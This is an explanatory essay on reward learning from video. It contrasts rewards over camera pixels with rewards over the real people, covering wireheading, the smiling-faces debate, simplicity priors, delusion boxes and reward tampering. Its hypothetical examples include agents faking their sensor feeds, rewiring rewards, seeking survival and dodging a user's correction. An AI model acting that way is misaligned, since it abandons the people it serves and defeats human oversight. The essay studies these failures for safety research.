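# Reward functions over a video feed and reward functions over the people behind it

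## Two readings of a reward learned from video

When an AI system learns its goal from recordings of the world, that goal could be about the world or about the recordings. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, gave an example in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Developers train an AI on videos of happy people, perhaps along with videos of sad people that carry a lower reward, hoping it will make people happy. The AI may instead fill the universe with videos of happy people, because those videos earned the reward in training.

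An *agent* is a system that chooses actions. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, and the agent in this example acts so as to make that number large. For a board game, programmers can write the reward function by hand. Happiness is much harder to write down, so developers may turn to *reward learning*, in which the system infers the function from examples, labels, comparisons or people's behaviour. At least two functions fit Armstrong's videos:

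- The *human reward*, or R1, depends on the state of the people who caused the recording. An agent that maximises R1 makes people happy.
- The *feed reward*, or R2, depends only on what the sensors record, in this case the pixels of a video. An agent that maximises R2 makes videos of happy people.

R2 has two versions, and neither requires anyone to be happy. If the reward depends only on the agent's own camera, the agent can satisfy it with one screen in front of the lens. If the reward counts videos anywhere, the agent has a reason to keep producing them.

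### From a person's state to a label

A training clip comes near the end of a chain of causes. Suppose a woman hears good news. Her state (her mood, and the hormones and nerve activity that go with it) changes her expression. Light bounces off her face into a camera, which records it as pixels, a grid of numbers. Someone watches the clip and labels it "happy", and the training program converts that label into reward. R1 takes its value from the woman's state, at the start of this chain, and R2 from the pixels.

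The agent receives only the pixels and the label. An *observation* is whatever reaches its sensors at one moment. The *latent state* is the part of the world that causes the observation and that the agent never observes directly. A capable agent also has a *world model*, a learned account of how latent states change and how they produce observations. R2 doesn't require a world model, but R1 does, because R1 can only apply to an agent that has an internal variable for the woman.

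Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, put the distinction in symbols. An action *a* moves the world from latent state *s* to *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives observation *o* with probability O(*o* | *s′*, *a*). Their "implemented reward" R̃(*o*) depends only on the observation, while their "intended reward" R\*(*s*) depends on the latent state. The feed reward has the form of R̃, and the human reward that of R\*.

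O depends on the action *a*, so an agent may be able to change what it observes without changing the underlying state. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state, so that O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) = O(*o* | *s′*). Telling the woman a joke is task-focused, while doctoring the camera's output is not. The boundary depends on what one includes in the state, since a doctored camera is also part of the world. In the video example, the relevant state is that of the people.

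The two rewards give the same values on the training clips. Let clip *i* show a person in state *s*ᵢ, with pixels *o*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ. R1 fits the clip if R1(*s*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, and R2 fits it if R2(*o*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ. If every clip is a genuine recording and everyone who looks happy was happy, both equations can hold for every *i*. More clips of the same sort would not distinguish the rewards, because they differ only in situations that the clips leave out.

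| Situation | Human reward (R1) | Feed reward (R2) |
|---|---|---|
| A happy person on film (in training) | High | High |
| A sad person on film (in training) | Low | Low |
| A happy person with no camera nearby | High | None |
| A synthetic video of a happy person who does not exist | None | High |
| A sad person who smiles for the camera | Low | High |

Any real training set will probably include some sad people who smile for the camera. Their labels will match the pixels rather than the people, which is one reason to expect R2 to fit somewhat better. Armstrong told AXRP that the feed reading always fits the data perfectly. He ranked the reading about people slightly below it and far above a theory about, say, stock prices, but said he had not proved this.

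### Wireheading and symbol grounding

An agent that makes videos instead of happy people is *wireheading*, which means it gets reward by controlling the measurement rather than achieving what the measurement was for. The word goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Africa and Ting recount that rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and did not pursue natural rewards such as food.

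Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tested the idea on a weather-controlling AI that gets reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite its own reward counter, threaten the people who set its reward, or make every barometer show a high reading. It could also build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading, because the agent takes over a narrow channel meant to measure the atmosphere. Flooding the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a different kind of failure, because the agent would be changing the atmosphere itself. The definition has no sharp boundary, since the small domes could grow and merge until one enclosed the planet, with no obvious point at which the wireheading stopped.

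Armstrong also notes that whether an agent is wireheading depends on what its designers wanted. A company that sells stock footage might want exactly R2, and an agent that produced endless happy videos would then be doing its job, so the clips alone can't show that R2 is the wrong reward.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal, and has separate names for tampering with the reward function and with that function's inputs. Putting a screen in front of the camera would be input tampering under this scheme. These distinctions help an engineer find the vulnerable component, but Armstrong's broader sense suits the video example better, because the outcome for the people is the same whichever component the agent tampers with.

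The example is also a case of *symbol grounding*, the problem of making an internal sign refer to a thing in the world and not merely to its appearance. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Vector Grounding?*, describes grounding as a connection between words and their referents. Armstrong argued in *Syntax, semantics and symbol grounding, simplified* that the problem is practical rather than abstract and philosophical. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he asks whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. On this view, crediting a thermostat with beliefs about temperature is problematic because its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature. By the same test, the internal sign for "happy" in an agent that pursues R2 looks well grounded throughout training, when smiles on film go with happy people, but it loses that grounding once the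 agent starts making its own films.

### The argument over smiling faces

The worry predates Armstrong's version. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned as the innate values of more powerful machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. Hibbard also warned that a reward for average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

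Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, read the reward differently. In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, he asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard replied on a mailing list in June 2006 that this reading was unfair. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by smiley-faces. He added that he had moved on to a newer design, in which the machine keeps relearning what human happiness is and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises.

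Yudkowsky answered the next day. He saw no relevant difference in the newer design, and he rejected the idea that the machine would be "fooled". A system that classes molecular smiley-faces as smiles looks foolish only when compared with what its programmers intended. While the system is weak, it cannot make such objects, so nobody gets the chance to label them "not a smile", and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

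*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a toy data set. The positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The system later encounters a fourth smile and some molecular smiley-faces. One rule accepts only the new smile and another also accepts the smiley-faces, but both fit every training example, as do many other rules. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 raised to that number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. What the system accepts therefore depends on how it generalises, which the training examples do not determine.

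Yudkowsky also argued that even a flawless smile detector would not save the plan, because a powerful enough machine could wire human faces into a permanent smile. Hibbard had attached the reward to the expression, which comes one link after the person's state in the causal chain, and a machine can take control of that link too. Hibbard later accepted much of this argument. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause AI agents to alter humans so that they express more happiness, and he classed the problem as a form of wireheading.

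Others still side with his original reply. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells the exchange and cites Hibbard among critics who think reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. That is a good objection if the machine cannot tell a smiley from a face, but it has little force against a machine that can tell them apart and is still rewarded for the smileys.

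### Strawberries, and two groups of people

A molecular smiley-face is still an object in the world, but *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how an AI could learn a goal about its sensor data instead. A teacher shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam and says which are which. The teacher means that the object causing the pixels is a strawberry, but the AI may learn that the pixel pattern itself is the goal. A picture held up to the webcam would then satisfy that goal. Yudkowsky calls a goal about the pixels *sensory* and a goal about their causes *causal*. R2 is a sensory goal and R1 is a causal one.

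He left this as an open problem and suggested a test. Researchers would need to produce an algorithm that can learn concepts at any level of its causal model, including sense data, and that can spoof its own senses. The algorithm passes if it pursues the causal goal even when it could spoof its senses instead.

Yudkowsky's companion piece, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, adds people to the setup. User1 selects objects and places them on a pedestal in front of the webcam, while User2 watches and presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry. After training, the AI could make a plastic strawberry good enough to deceive User2, or build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Any check would count both as successes, because the button was pressed.

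Yudkowsky argues that concepts further along the chain should fit the labels better, at least for an AI able to understand them. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No theory about strawberries explains that label, but the theory that a positive example is whatever gets the button pressed easily explains both the scarf and every case in which a real strawberry led User2 to press the button.

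For videos of happy people, "the people behind the feed" could mean the people on film or the people who film them or label the clips, since both groups help to cause the data. Armstrong's R1 concerns the people on film. A learner might instead attach its reward to the labeller's belief that a clip looks happy. That reward would also depend on the latent state of a real person, but it would be the wrong reward, because an agent could maximise it by staging convincing scenes or manipulating the labeller while the people on film stayed miserable.

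In a question-and-answer thread about Aligned AI, Armstrong conceded that the feed reading is more compatible with the training. He thought an AI would be safer if it also considered that people may have meant the human reading, and pursued both. This depends on a learner finding the human reward among all the functions that fit its data. So the central question is which reading a learner will adopt, and how the agent will act on it once it can make its own videos.

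## Why the simplest explanations fall into two classes

Countless reward functions fit a finite set of labelled clips, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. One common rule is a *simplicity prior*, which favours short explanations by halving a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its description. Armstrong's case for taking R1 seriously depends on roughly this kind of rule.

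### Scoring a hypothesis about the reward

A short hypothesis that gets most of the labels wrong is no use, so the score has to combine length with fit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do this by treating learning as compression. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels to someone who already has the clips. The sender transmits a hypothesis *h* and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels exactly. The total cost in bits is

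cost(*h*) = L(*h*) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(*y*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ)

Here L(*h*) is the length of the hypothesis, and p(*y*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ) is the probability that *h* assigns to the actual label of clip *i*. A label with probability 1 adds nothing to the total, a label with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a label with probability near 0 adds many bits. The best hypothesis has the lowest total.

R2 fits the labels very well because the people who labelled the clips saw only the pixels. If they labelled consistently, a rule from pixels to labels can reproduce every label. R2 is as long as the description of how a happy clip looks.

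The length of R1 depends on which variables the learner already has. Describing a person and her moods from scratch would take a very long program. But a learner that has observed a lot of human behaviour probably has a variable for the mood of the person on screen, because moods help predict what people do next. R1 then only has to refer to that variable.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Joe Carlsmith gives rough numbers for this idea while discussing a different problem, whether training will produce AIs that fake good behaviour. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most about a million of a network's trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Pointing to a concept that the model already has should take far less information. If a model holds 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, each can have its own 50-bit name, so the average pointer need not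 exceed 50 bits.

Unrelated quantities do much worse. Suppose that half the clips are labeled "happy" and half "sad". A rule based on share prices would predict the labels no better than a coin flip, so encoding the labels for 1,000 clips would take about 1,000 bits. The learner could search through 2^50 unrelated quantities for one that happened to match, but the best match would save only about 50 bits, and specifying it would take about 50 bits.

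The causal chain from a person's mood to the pixels has many intermediate links, such as the tension in a cheek muscle, the light leaving the face and the voltages on the camera's chip. Some of these fit the labels almost as well as the pixels do, but they are harder to specify. For example, a reward for the light crossing an imaginary plane ten centimetres in front of the lens has to include the plane's position, a concept the learner doesn't otherwise use. Pixels are easy to specify because the learner receives them directly, and moods are easy to specify because the learner uses the concept all the time. We can therefore expect most short hypotheses to be about either pixels or moods.

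However, some simple explanations lie between the people's mood and the video feed. Smiles are an everyday concept, so they are simple to specify, and they will match the labels better than mood does if the labellers went by smiles. The labeller's opinion of a clip is another simple and accurate candidate. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has a related worry that simulating a human judge may be simpler than reporting the truth. It therefore seems better to define the two classes by what would satisfy the reward. An agent can maximise smiles, approving labellers or happy-looking pixels while everyone on film is miserable, so for practical purposes these all belong with R2, and R1 includes only rewards that depend on how the people are actually doing.

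### How far behind is the human reward?

In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong ranked R1 just behind R2 "in say probability, or simplicity, or fit", but gave no figure for the gap. He strongly believed that an AI with a good world model shouldn't find R1 too hard to reach, but this hadn't been proven, and he wanted both theoretical and experimental work on it.

Suppose there are 1,000 clips, and 2% of the labels don't match the person's real state. R2 reproduces every label and needs no corrections. R1 predicts 980 labels correctly and gets 20 wrong. If R1 allows for a 2% error rate, each label it predicts correctly takes −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.029 bits, to encode, and each one it gets wrong takes −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64 bits. The total is about 141 bits, or 0.1414 bits per clip. R1 is therefore the simpler explanation only if its description is more than 141 bits shorter than R2's.

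| Clips (invented) | Labels false to the person's state | Cost of errors under R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (one clip) | 11 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | 141 bits |
| 1,000 | 5% | 286 bits |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1,414 bits |

If none of the labels are false, only length determines which reward function ranks first. R1 might then come first, contrary to Armstrong's ranking, because a pointer to someone's mood could be shorter than a description of happy-looking pixels. But a learner that models people well enough to have a variable for mood very likely has one for "looks happy" too, and R2 can point to that. If the two pointers are about equally long, a few false labels are enough to favour R2.

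The 141-bit figure also depends on the learner being able to see through a fake smile. If it knew only that 2% of appearances are misleading, and not which ones, then under R1 it would give each label a 98% chance of matching the appearance. Every label would match, which reduces the 141 bits to about 29. So R1 is at a greater disadvantage when the learner reads people better than the labellers do. Yudkowsky expected this problem to appear late for a similar reason. An AI might understand strawberries during development but understand the psychology of the person labelling them only later, and a concept that includes the labeller's psychology would start to separate the examples better only then.

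Collecting more clips doesn't help R1 if the same share of their labels is recognisably false. The total penalty for R1's errors grows with the number of clips, while the descriptions of R1 and R2 stay the same length, so R2 must eventually score better, however much longer its description is.

Marty and colleagues tested this kind of switch on neural networks that had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. Each image contained clues in the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark at the edge. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable. In one set of tests, the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. They measured the length of each rule by how quickly a network learned it when no other clue was informative, so a "simple" rule here is one that a network learns from few examples.

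Networks trained on little data relied on colour, then switched to shape as the data grew. In the watermark tests, they switched from shape to the watermarks as the data grew. The data-set sizes the theory predicted for these switches had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes, although the networks switched more gradually than the theory implied.

If R1 resembles the digit's shape and R2 the watermark, a learner may prefer R1 in a middle range of data. The analogy is fairly loose, because the networks in the experiment were classifiers with no reward to pursue and no people to model. Still, the experiment supports the assumption that networks trade length against fit roughly as the formula describes.

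### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a programmer could design a language in which a single symbol stands for "the person on film is happy". The usual answer to this problem is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most a constant.

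Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why this defence is weaker than it sounds. The constant matters less and less as the data grow if the two languages are fixed in advance, but for one particular sequence of data, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference in complexity "literally anything". A 141-bit lead of one hypothesis over another could easily disappear in a different language.

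For a trained network, the relevant language is whatever its architecture and training make easy to learn. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives some reason to think this language is not strange. It presents a close link between keeping a network's weights small, a standard training practice, and preferring short programs. But it also notes that someone could choose a programming language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data.

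*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, because its author knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. That doubt matters a great deal in science but less here, since R1 and R2 can both describe the clips accurately and the open question is which one a network will adopt.

The argument also risks being circular. Carlsmith warns that if "simple" means only "likely", then saying a hypothesis is likely because it is simple explains nothing. Armstrong's phrase about probability, simplicity or fit does not separate these ideas. To test his claim properly, researchers would have to measure how hard R1 and R2 are for a given network to learn, as Marty and colleagues did for colours and watermarks.

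The length of R1 would vary from one network to another. A small image classifier that has never modelled a person has no short version of R1, because it would have to learn the concept of a person before it could use it. Pretraining on varied data should shorten R1, because the network would already have learned much of what R1 requires.

Even a detailed world model might not contain people in a convenient form. In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the task is to locate a "glider", a small pattern that travels across a grid, inside a model that describes only the individual cells. Finding a strawberry within quantum field theory would be difficult for the same reason. A learner that modelled the world as particles might predict a woman's every movement and still have no variable for her mood. R1 would then have to define her mood in terms of particles.

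### Too many hypotheses

Even if R1 is short, it competes with a vast number of other hypotheses. In a reply to Armstrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that Armstrong's picture might work in a tiny world model with only two hypotheses, but that a high-dimensional world model has exponentially many, and the weight on happy humans would be exponentially small. His premise is realistic, since even a picture of one digit above another contains hundreds of features that could explain its label.

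Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, answered that the "happy humans" hypothesis has exponentially many variants too, and that what matters is the combined weight of every hypothesis whose fulfilment would make people happy. The arithmetic of a simplicity prior supports him when the variants differ only in harmless details. Suppose a version of R1 takes 100 bits, and there are 2^20 ways to add 20 bits of irrelevant detail to it. Each longer version has a weight of 2^−120, but their combined weight is 2^−100, the same as the original's.

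The commenter JBlack accepted this only for irrelevant details. Each relevant dimension makes the whole space of hypotheses grow much faster than the part in which people end up happy. Whether the happy people are free to leave might be one such dimension. JBlack added that many irrelevant dimensions can also be dangerous, because the same clips then cover the space more thinly and leave far more alternatives open.

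Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, suggested an extreme case. A person might want a large bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and then want a small one. Everything the person has done so far would also fit a permanent wish for a large balance. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour gave some sign of one. A simplicity prior partly justifies this, because specifying the reversal and when it happens takes extra bits. The prior doesn't help with JBlack's relevant dimensions, where the bad alternative may be just as short as the good one.

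Pope returned to the subject in 2024 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay with Nora Belrose that attacks the step from "there are more hypotheses of this kind" to "training will probably produce one". Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet networks do learn to add. This is strong evidence against estimating a hypothesis's weight by counting. But it doesn't favour R1 over R2, because networks in such tests generalise to more problems of the same sort, and the two rewards agree on more clips of the same sort.

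The essay also disputes the assumption that a network has one definite goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, given that the dots around it are usually flies. Belrose and Pope hold that there is no precise inner goal to discover, and that all that matters is whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. If so, R1 and R2 may be two descriptions of the same habits while the agent only watches genuine clips. The distinction matters again when the agent can make a video, because its habits will then lead it to do either what R1 rewards or what R2 rewards.

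Jon Garcia, another commenter on Armstrong's proposal, wanted designers to build in a preference for hidden causes. He imagined a learner that uses a *generative model* to explain its sensory data by hidden states, and whose values apply to those states instead of to the data. Such a learner would treat a smile as evidence of something good. Garcia argued that R1 deserves priority because other people's happiness predicts both the images and the labels, while R2 explains the data only by video files and a player.

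Simplicity alone doesn't give R1 that priority. A learner that pursues R2 can predict its images with the same generative model, including the people in it, so the model explains the images equally well whichever reward the learner attaches to it. Garcia's proposal is more convincing as engineering advice. He thought that the usual direct mapping from sensory data to value could offer only crude heuristics, and a different design might make R1 easier to learn than R2.

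### Finding people without finding what they want

Suppose a learner adopts R1 and correctly locates the people behind the videos. To give them what they want, it may have to infer their preferences from their behaviour, a task known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Relying on simplicity causes problems here too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that, under a mild condition on the description language, a simplicity prior cannot separate a person's preferences from her errors in pursuing them.

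The setup favours the learner by giving it a perfect model of the environment and the person's *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. The learner tries to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into actions and includes all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

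A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the gamble and be acting sensibly, or she may want money and misjudge the odds. Both explanations fit the same purchases. Watching her longer can't show which is right, because the learner already knows everything she would do.

Without further assumptions, any reward function R is possible, because some planner ignores R and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent does, some possible reward function gives it at least half of the greatest *regret* possible in its environment. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved.

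Researchers usually escape such results by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured each pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They found three degenerate pairs that are compatible with any policy:

- The planner outputs π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the woman wants nothing.
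- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward Rπ is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. On this account she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −Rπ. On this account she fails at everything.

These pairs are short because a short program can build each of them from any compatible pair. The program applies p to R to obtain π, then uses a few more instructions to turn π into the degenerate pair. If those steps add at most *c* bits, each degenerate pair is within *c* bits of the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable when *c* is small. An agent that adopted Rπ as the woman's reward would see nothing to improve in her life and would have her go on buying tickets.

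Reversing her preferences is just as easy. If −p is the planner defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) also fits everything she does. A woman who wants to be rich and is bad at it behaves exactly like one who wants to be poor and is good at it. The lengths of the two pairs differ by at most *c* bits. Even 10 bits would shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000, but the proof doesn't establish which pair is shorter, so the shift could favor the reversed reward.

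The argument rests partly on a conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann that any reasonable account of a person's preferences and biases is considerably longer than the degenerate pairs. Such an account would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay, and why the effect seems greater for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and attempts to find a simple theory of rationality have long failed.

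This is suggestive, but a long account can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Physics has degenerate theories too, such as an empty initial universe with a "law" that lists every event in history, and few people conclude from them that simplicity is useless there. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The reversed reward would remain a problem, because that result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

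Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. The labels on the happy videos provide some of the same information. The learner can infer from them that happiness counts in a person's favour, which excludes the reversed reward as far as happiness is concerned, but it can't infer whether the woman wants the ticket or the money.

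The more recent *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that people are still learning, instead of the usual assumption that they already act almost optimally. In one version, the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. In another, her behaviour settles into choosing better actions more often than worse ones, with random mistakes. The paper proves that some methods of inferring her preferences have guarantees under these assumptions, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

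## Formal results on agents that can alter their own observations

The difference between R1 and R2 matters when an agent can interfere with its own sensors. Several mathematical papers examine ideal agents that can, and many of these papers build on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of a perfect reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from its rewards how to get more of them. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can reason precisely about what it would do.

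### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents a *delusion box*, a function *d* that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). The agent chooses *d*, because each of its actions includes a program for the box. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent could program it to show happy people whatever was happening outside.

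Ring and Orseau argue that three of the four agents they studied would use the box. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can have the box set the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists would hold it back. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward the agent expects from honest work if it does. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P*r̄* + (1 − P), since honest work can't earn more than 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

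P > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the amount halves with every step of delay. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, while the box could display the right observations in three. It will use the box if P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%. Of the four agents, this one is closest to an agent that pursues R2, because its utility depends on the content of its observations. Using the box also cuts it off from its real observations, whereas the reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

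A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, would use the box to make its observations predictable. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has little use for the box because it would learn nothing about the world from a feed it wrote itself, but it also has no particular reason to make anyone happy.

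Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. Their statement about knowledge-seeking assumes an agent that already knows the true environment, and they claim only that this agent won't use the delusion box consistently. But the central point requires little formalism. If an agent's utility depends only on its observations and it can write those observations, it gains nothing by improving the world outside.

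An agent with a delusion box may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box supplies maximum reward for as long as the agent's code stays intact. A goal-seeking agent that blinds itself can't watch for threats, so before doing so it might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating whatever could threaten it.

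*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally proves that a similar incentive exists. The agent has an action called REWIRE that fixes all its future rewards at a high level, and an optimal reward maximiser has reason to take it. This is not surprising, because the proof assumes that even half of this level exceeds every legitimate reward. The paper also constructs a case in which the optimal agent passes through a catastrophic state to reach a large reward beyond it.

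### Utility over a world model

Hibbard, whose smiling-faces proposal Yudkowsky had criticised, thought that human beings suggested a way to avoid this problem. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cared about their happiness. He was judging his mental model of the dogs, which he had built from observations, rather than the observations themselves. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he knows it is make-believe and doesn't revise his picture of the real world to match.

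Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives an agent the same arrangement in two steps. The agent learns a model *q* of its environment, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states. The agent averages the utilities of every *z* consistent with *h*, weighted by probability. Including actions in *h* matters because if the agent switches on a delusion box, *h* records that decision. Under an accurate model, the cheerful pictures that follow are then not evidence of cheerful people.

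Suppose an agent can either do honest work, which makes people happy with probability 0.8, or switch on a fake video feed. The fake feed always shows happy people, but the real people are then happy with probability 0.1. The camera is accurate unless the agent fakes the feed, and each reward function gives 1 for happiness and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Expected feed reward (R2) | Expected human reward (R1) |
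|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake feed | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises R2 chooses the fake feed, which is worth 1, over honest work, which is worth 0.8. Under R1 the fake feed is worth only 0.1, so an agent that maximises R1 chooses honest work.

Hibbard's own examples rely on a different drawback of self-delusion, the loss of information. In one of them, a variable that the agent can observe directly takes a new random value every fourth step, and the agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the variable. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that fakes its observations has to guess on every step, so it averages 0.5. This drawback would disappear in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look. Even then, the R1 agent in the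 happiness example has a reason to work honestly, because faking the feed doesn't make people happier.

Hibbard proved that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function to make the fake feed attractive, provided that the environment can't read or alter its program, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function, and an R1 agent would foresee that becoming an R2 agent leads to the fake feed and few happy people.

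This approach works only if the learned model contains something that corresponds to people's happiness and the agent can find it. The designers can't point to a variable in advance because the model doesn't exist yet, so they have to supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the agent to match to some structure in the model once it has learned one. Hibbard acknowledges that the match may fail. The agent may also match the specification to the wrong structure. If the specification is a set of videos of happy people, a variable for happy-looking pictures fits it at least as well as a variable for happy people, so the original ambiguity returns.

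The model must also be accurate. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. As an example, he imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of large errors, but an agent could model most things very well and still be wrong about whether a particular intervention makes people happy.

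Hibbard's evidence against self-delusion consists of two small examples, and he says he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The later paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over histories and proves that an optimal policy exists. This result doesn't favour R1, because a utility function over histories can be defined on the pixels alone.

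### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic way to find these incentives. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase the reward it observes. This requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward.

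If the diagram has no such path, the agent has no such goal, but a path alone doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Showing that tampering benefits the agent also requires numbers, such as the 1 against 0.8 in the fake feed example. Africa and Ting derive general conditions under which manipulating the measurement is strictly better for the agent than working on the task.

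Everitt and colleagues distinguish *input tampering*, such as putting a screen in front of the camera, from *reward function tampering*, in which they include tampering with the feedback that trains the function. They illustrate input tampering with a small grid on which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent can stick a picture of a diamond onto part of its camera lens by stepping on a certain tile. It earns the most by covering its whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

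Agents can avoid the incentive to tamper with their reward function if they judge every possible future by the function they have now, because rewriting it would then gain them nothing. Whether people can still correct such an agent depends on how it predicts its own later actions. In another grid, the agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks, and a user is ready to change it to one that rewards diamonds. An agent that foresees how the change would affect its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

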